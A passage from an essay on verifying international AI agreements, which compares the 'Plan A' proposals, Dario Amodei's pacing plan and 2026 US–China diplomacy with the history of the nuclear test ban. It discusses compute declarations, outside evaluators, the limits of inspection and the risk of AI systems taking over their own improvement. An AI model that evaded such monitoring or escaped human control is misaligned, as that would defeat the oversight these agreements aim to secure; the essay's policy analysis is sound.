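Some of this has changed in three years. Engineers have designs for recorders and memory wipes, but nobody has shown that they work between hostile states. Baker considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and his cost estimates assumed that ordinary chips could not be used to evade the rules. Pluralis-8B, whose contributors mostly used consumer chips, has since weakened that assumption a little, although its training run was tiny compared with frontier runs. He also thought governments would be unwilling to pay much for verification because AI security was a low priority, though he allowed that this might change. By the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese presidents were discussing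 the subject at summits.

A small start does not always lead to a larger system. The 1963 treaty was also a limited agreement that each side could monitor, and diplomats took another 33 years to finish the text of a full ban. The nuclear inspections that Baker describes expanded after the discoveries in Iraq frightened governments. After 1963, the fallout that had frightened the public mostly stopped, and so did much of the pressure for a full ban.

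### Inspections without a bargain

The critics of Plan A mostly accept that governments could monitor large data centres. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification cannot create a bargain when one side finds the terms unacceptable. To attract China, Plan A offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. China's leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

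Friedman also uses the plan's own estimates against it. Its contributors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they put the risk that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. They want declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute within about three years, but they concede that core work on inspection and reliable reporting has not started or is behind schedule.

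These figures count against Plan A as a forecast, but its designers offered it as a recommendation, which can be sound even if it is unlikely to be followed. The objection about terms is harder to answer. It matches what happened in Geneva, where the weapons laboratories wanted to test regardless of what the instruments could detect. Friedman suggests starting cooperation with notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangerous abilities and conditional relief from export controls. This is close to Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system.

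Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A would let governments see everything but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American ones think it should be banned, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The underlying threat is that each country could destroy the other's data centres.

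The critic contrasts detecting a dangerous advance in AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can clearly show missiles in the air. A panel of experts would have to judge whether an AI advance was dangerous, and experts often disagree. In 1959 the experts also disagreed, but only about whether a tremor was a bomb, and everyone knew what the treaty would say about bombs. With AI, governments could have a complete record of a training run and still dispute whether it was dangerous.

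One of the plan's contributors replied that even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on having none, and invited the critic to propose a better one. The critic had also doubted that China would see any need for a deal, since it is only about eight months behind and leads in many other industries. The contributor conceded that this would weaken Beijing's motive but said it would strengthen Washington's, because whoever is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. The critic accepted that. By this reasoning, negotiators need a time when both governments think they might lose.

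### The positions of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI that builds AI. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many in the industry think that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

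Asking for tools before a treaty follows the same order as in 1958, when the Soviet government took technical studies as a promise of a treaty. The signers may avoid that misunderstanding because they asked only for tools. But the same history shows that a government can treat unfinished tools as a reason to wait.

In September Amodei published his own plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies first admit permanent outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." Amodei called the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place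 inside banks. The evaluators might settle doubts among American companies, but they could enter a Chinese laboratory only if Beijing agreed.

Amodei accepts part of the adversary argument. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chip exports to continue and that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would, among other things, set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. The head of a company that sells AI has a commercial interest in slowing down only if his rivals do, but governments also have an interest in slowing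 down only if their rivals do.

Some in China saw Amodei's plan much as Soviet officials had seen American demands for controls. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei defends export controls alongside cooperation, which makes it easy to see his plan that way.

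President Trump's objection does not depend on Chinese cheating. Alberto quotes Trump's reply to the September proposal, "whoever wins AI wins." On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the technology needed careful watching but that he opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Perfect monitoring would not remove his objection, just as it would not have removed Teller's. On the same day Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

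The two governments are nevertheless talking. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In the account of his speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he did not mention limits on training or ways to check them.

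The Shenzhen summit added one promise. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency reported a more general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. Neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping such a promise, because a strike an officer approved looks the same from outside as one a machine chose.

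The United States had tightened its chip restrictions on China only days before the summit, and China had threatened countermeasures. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.
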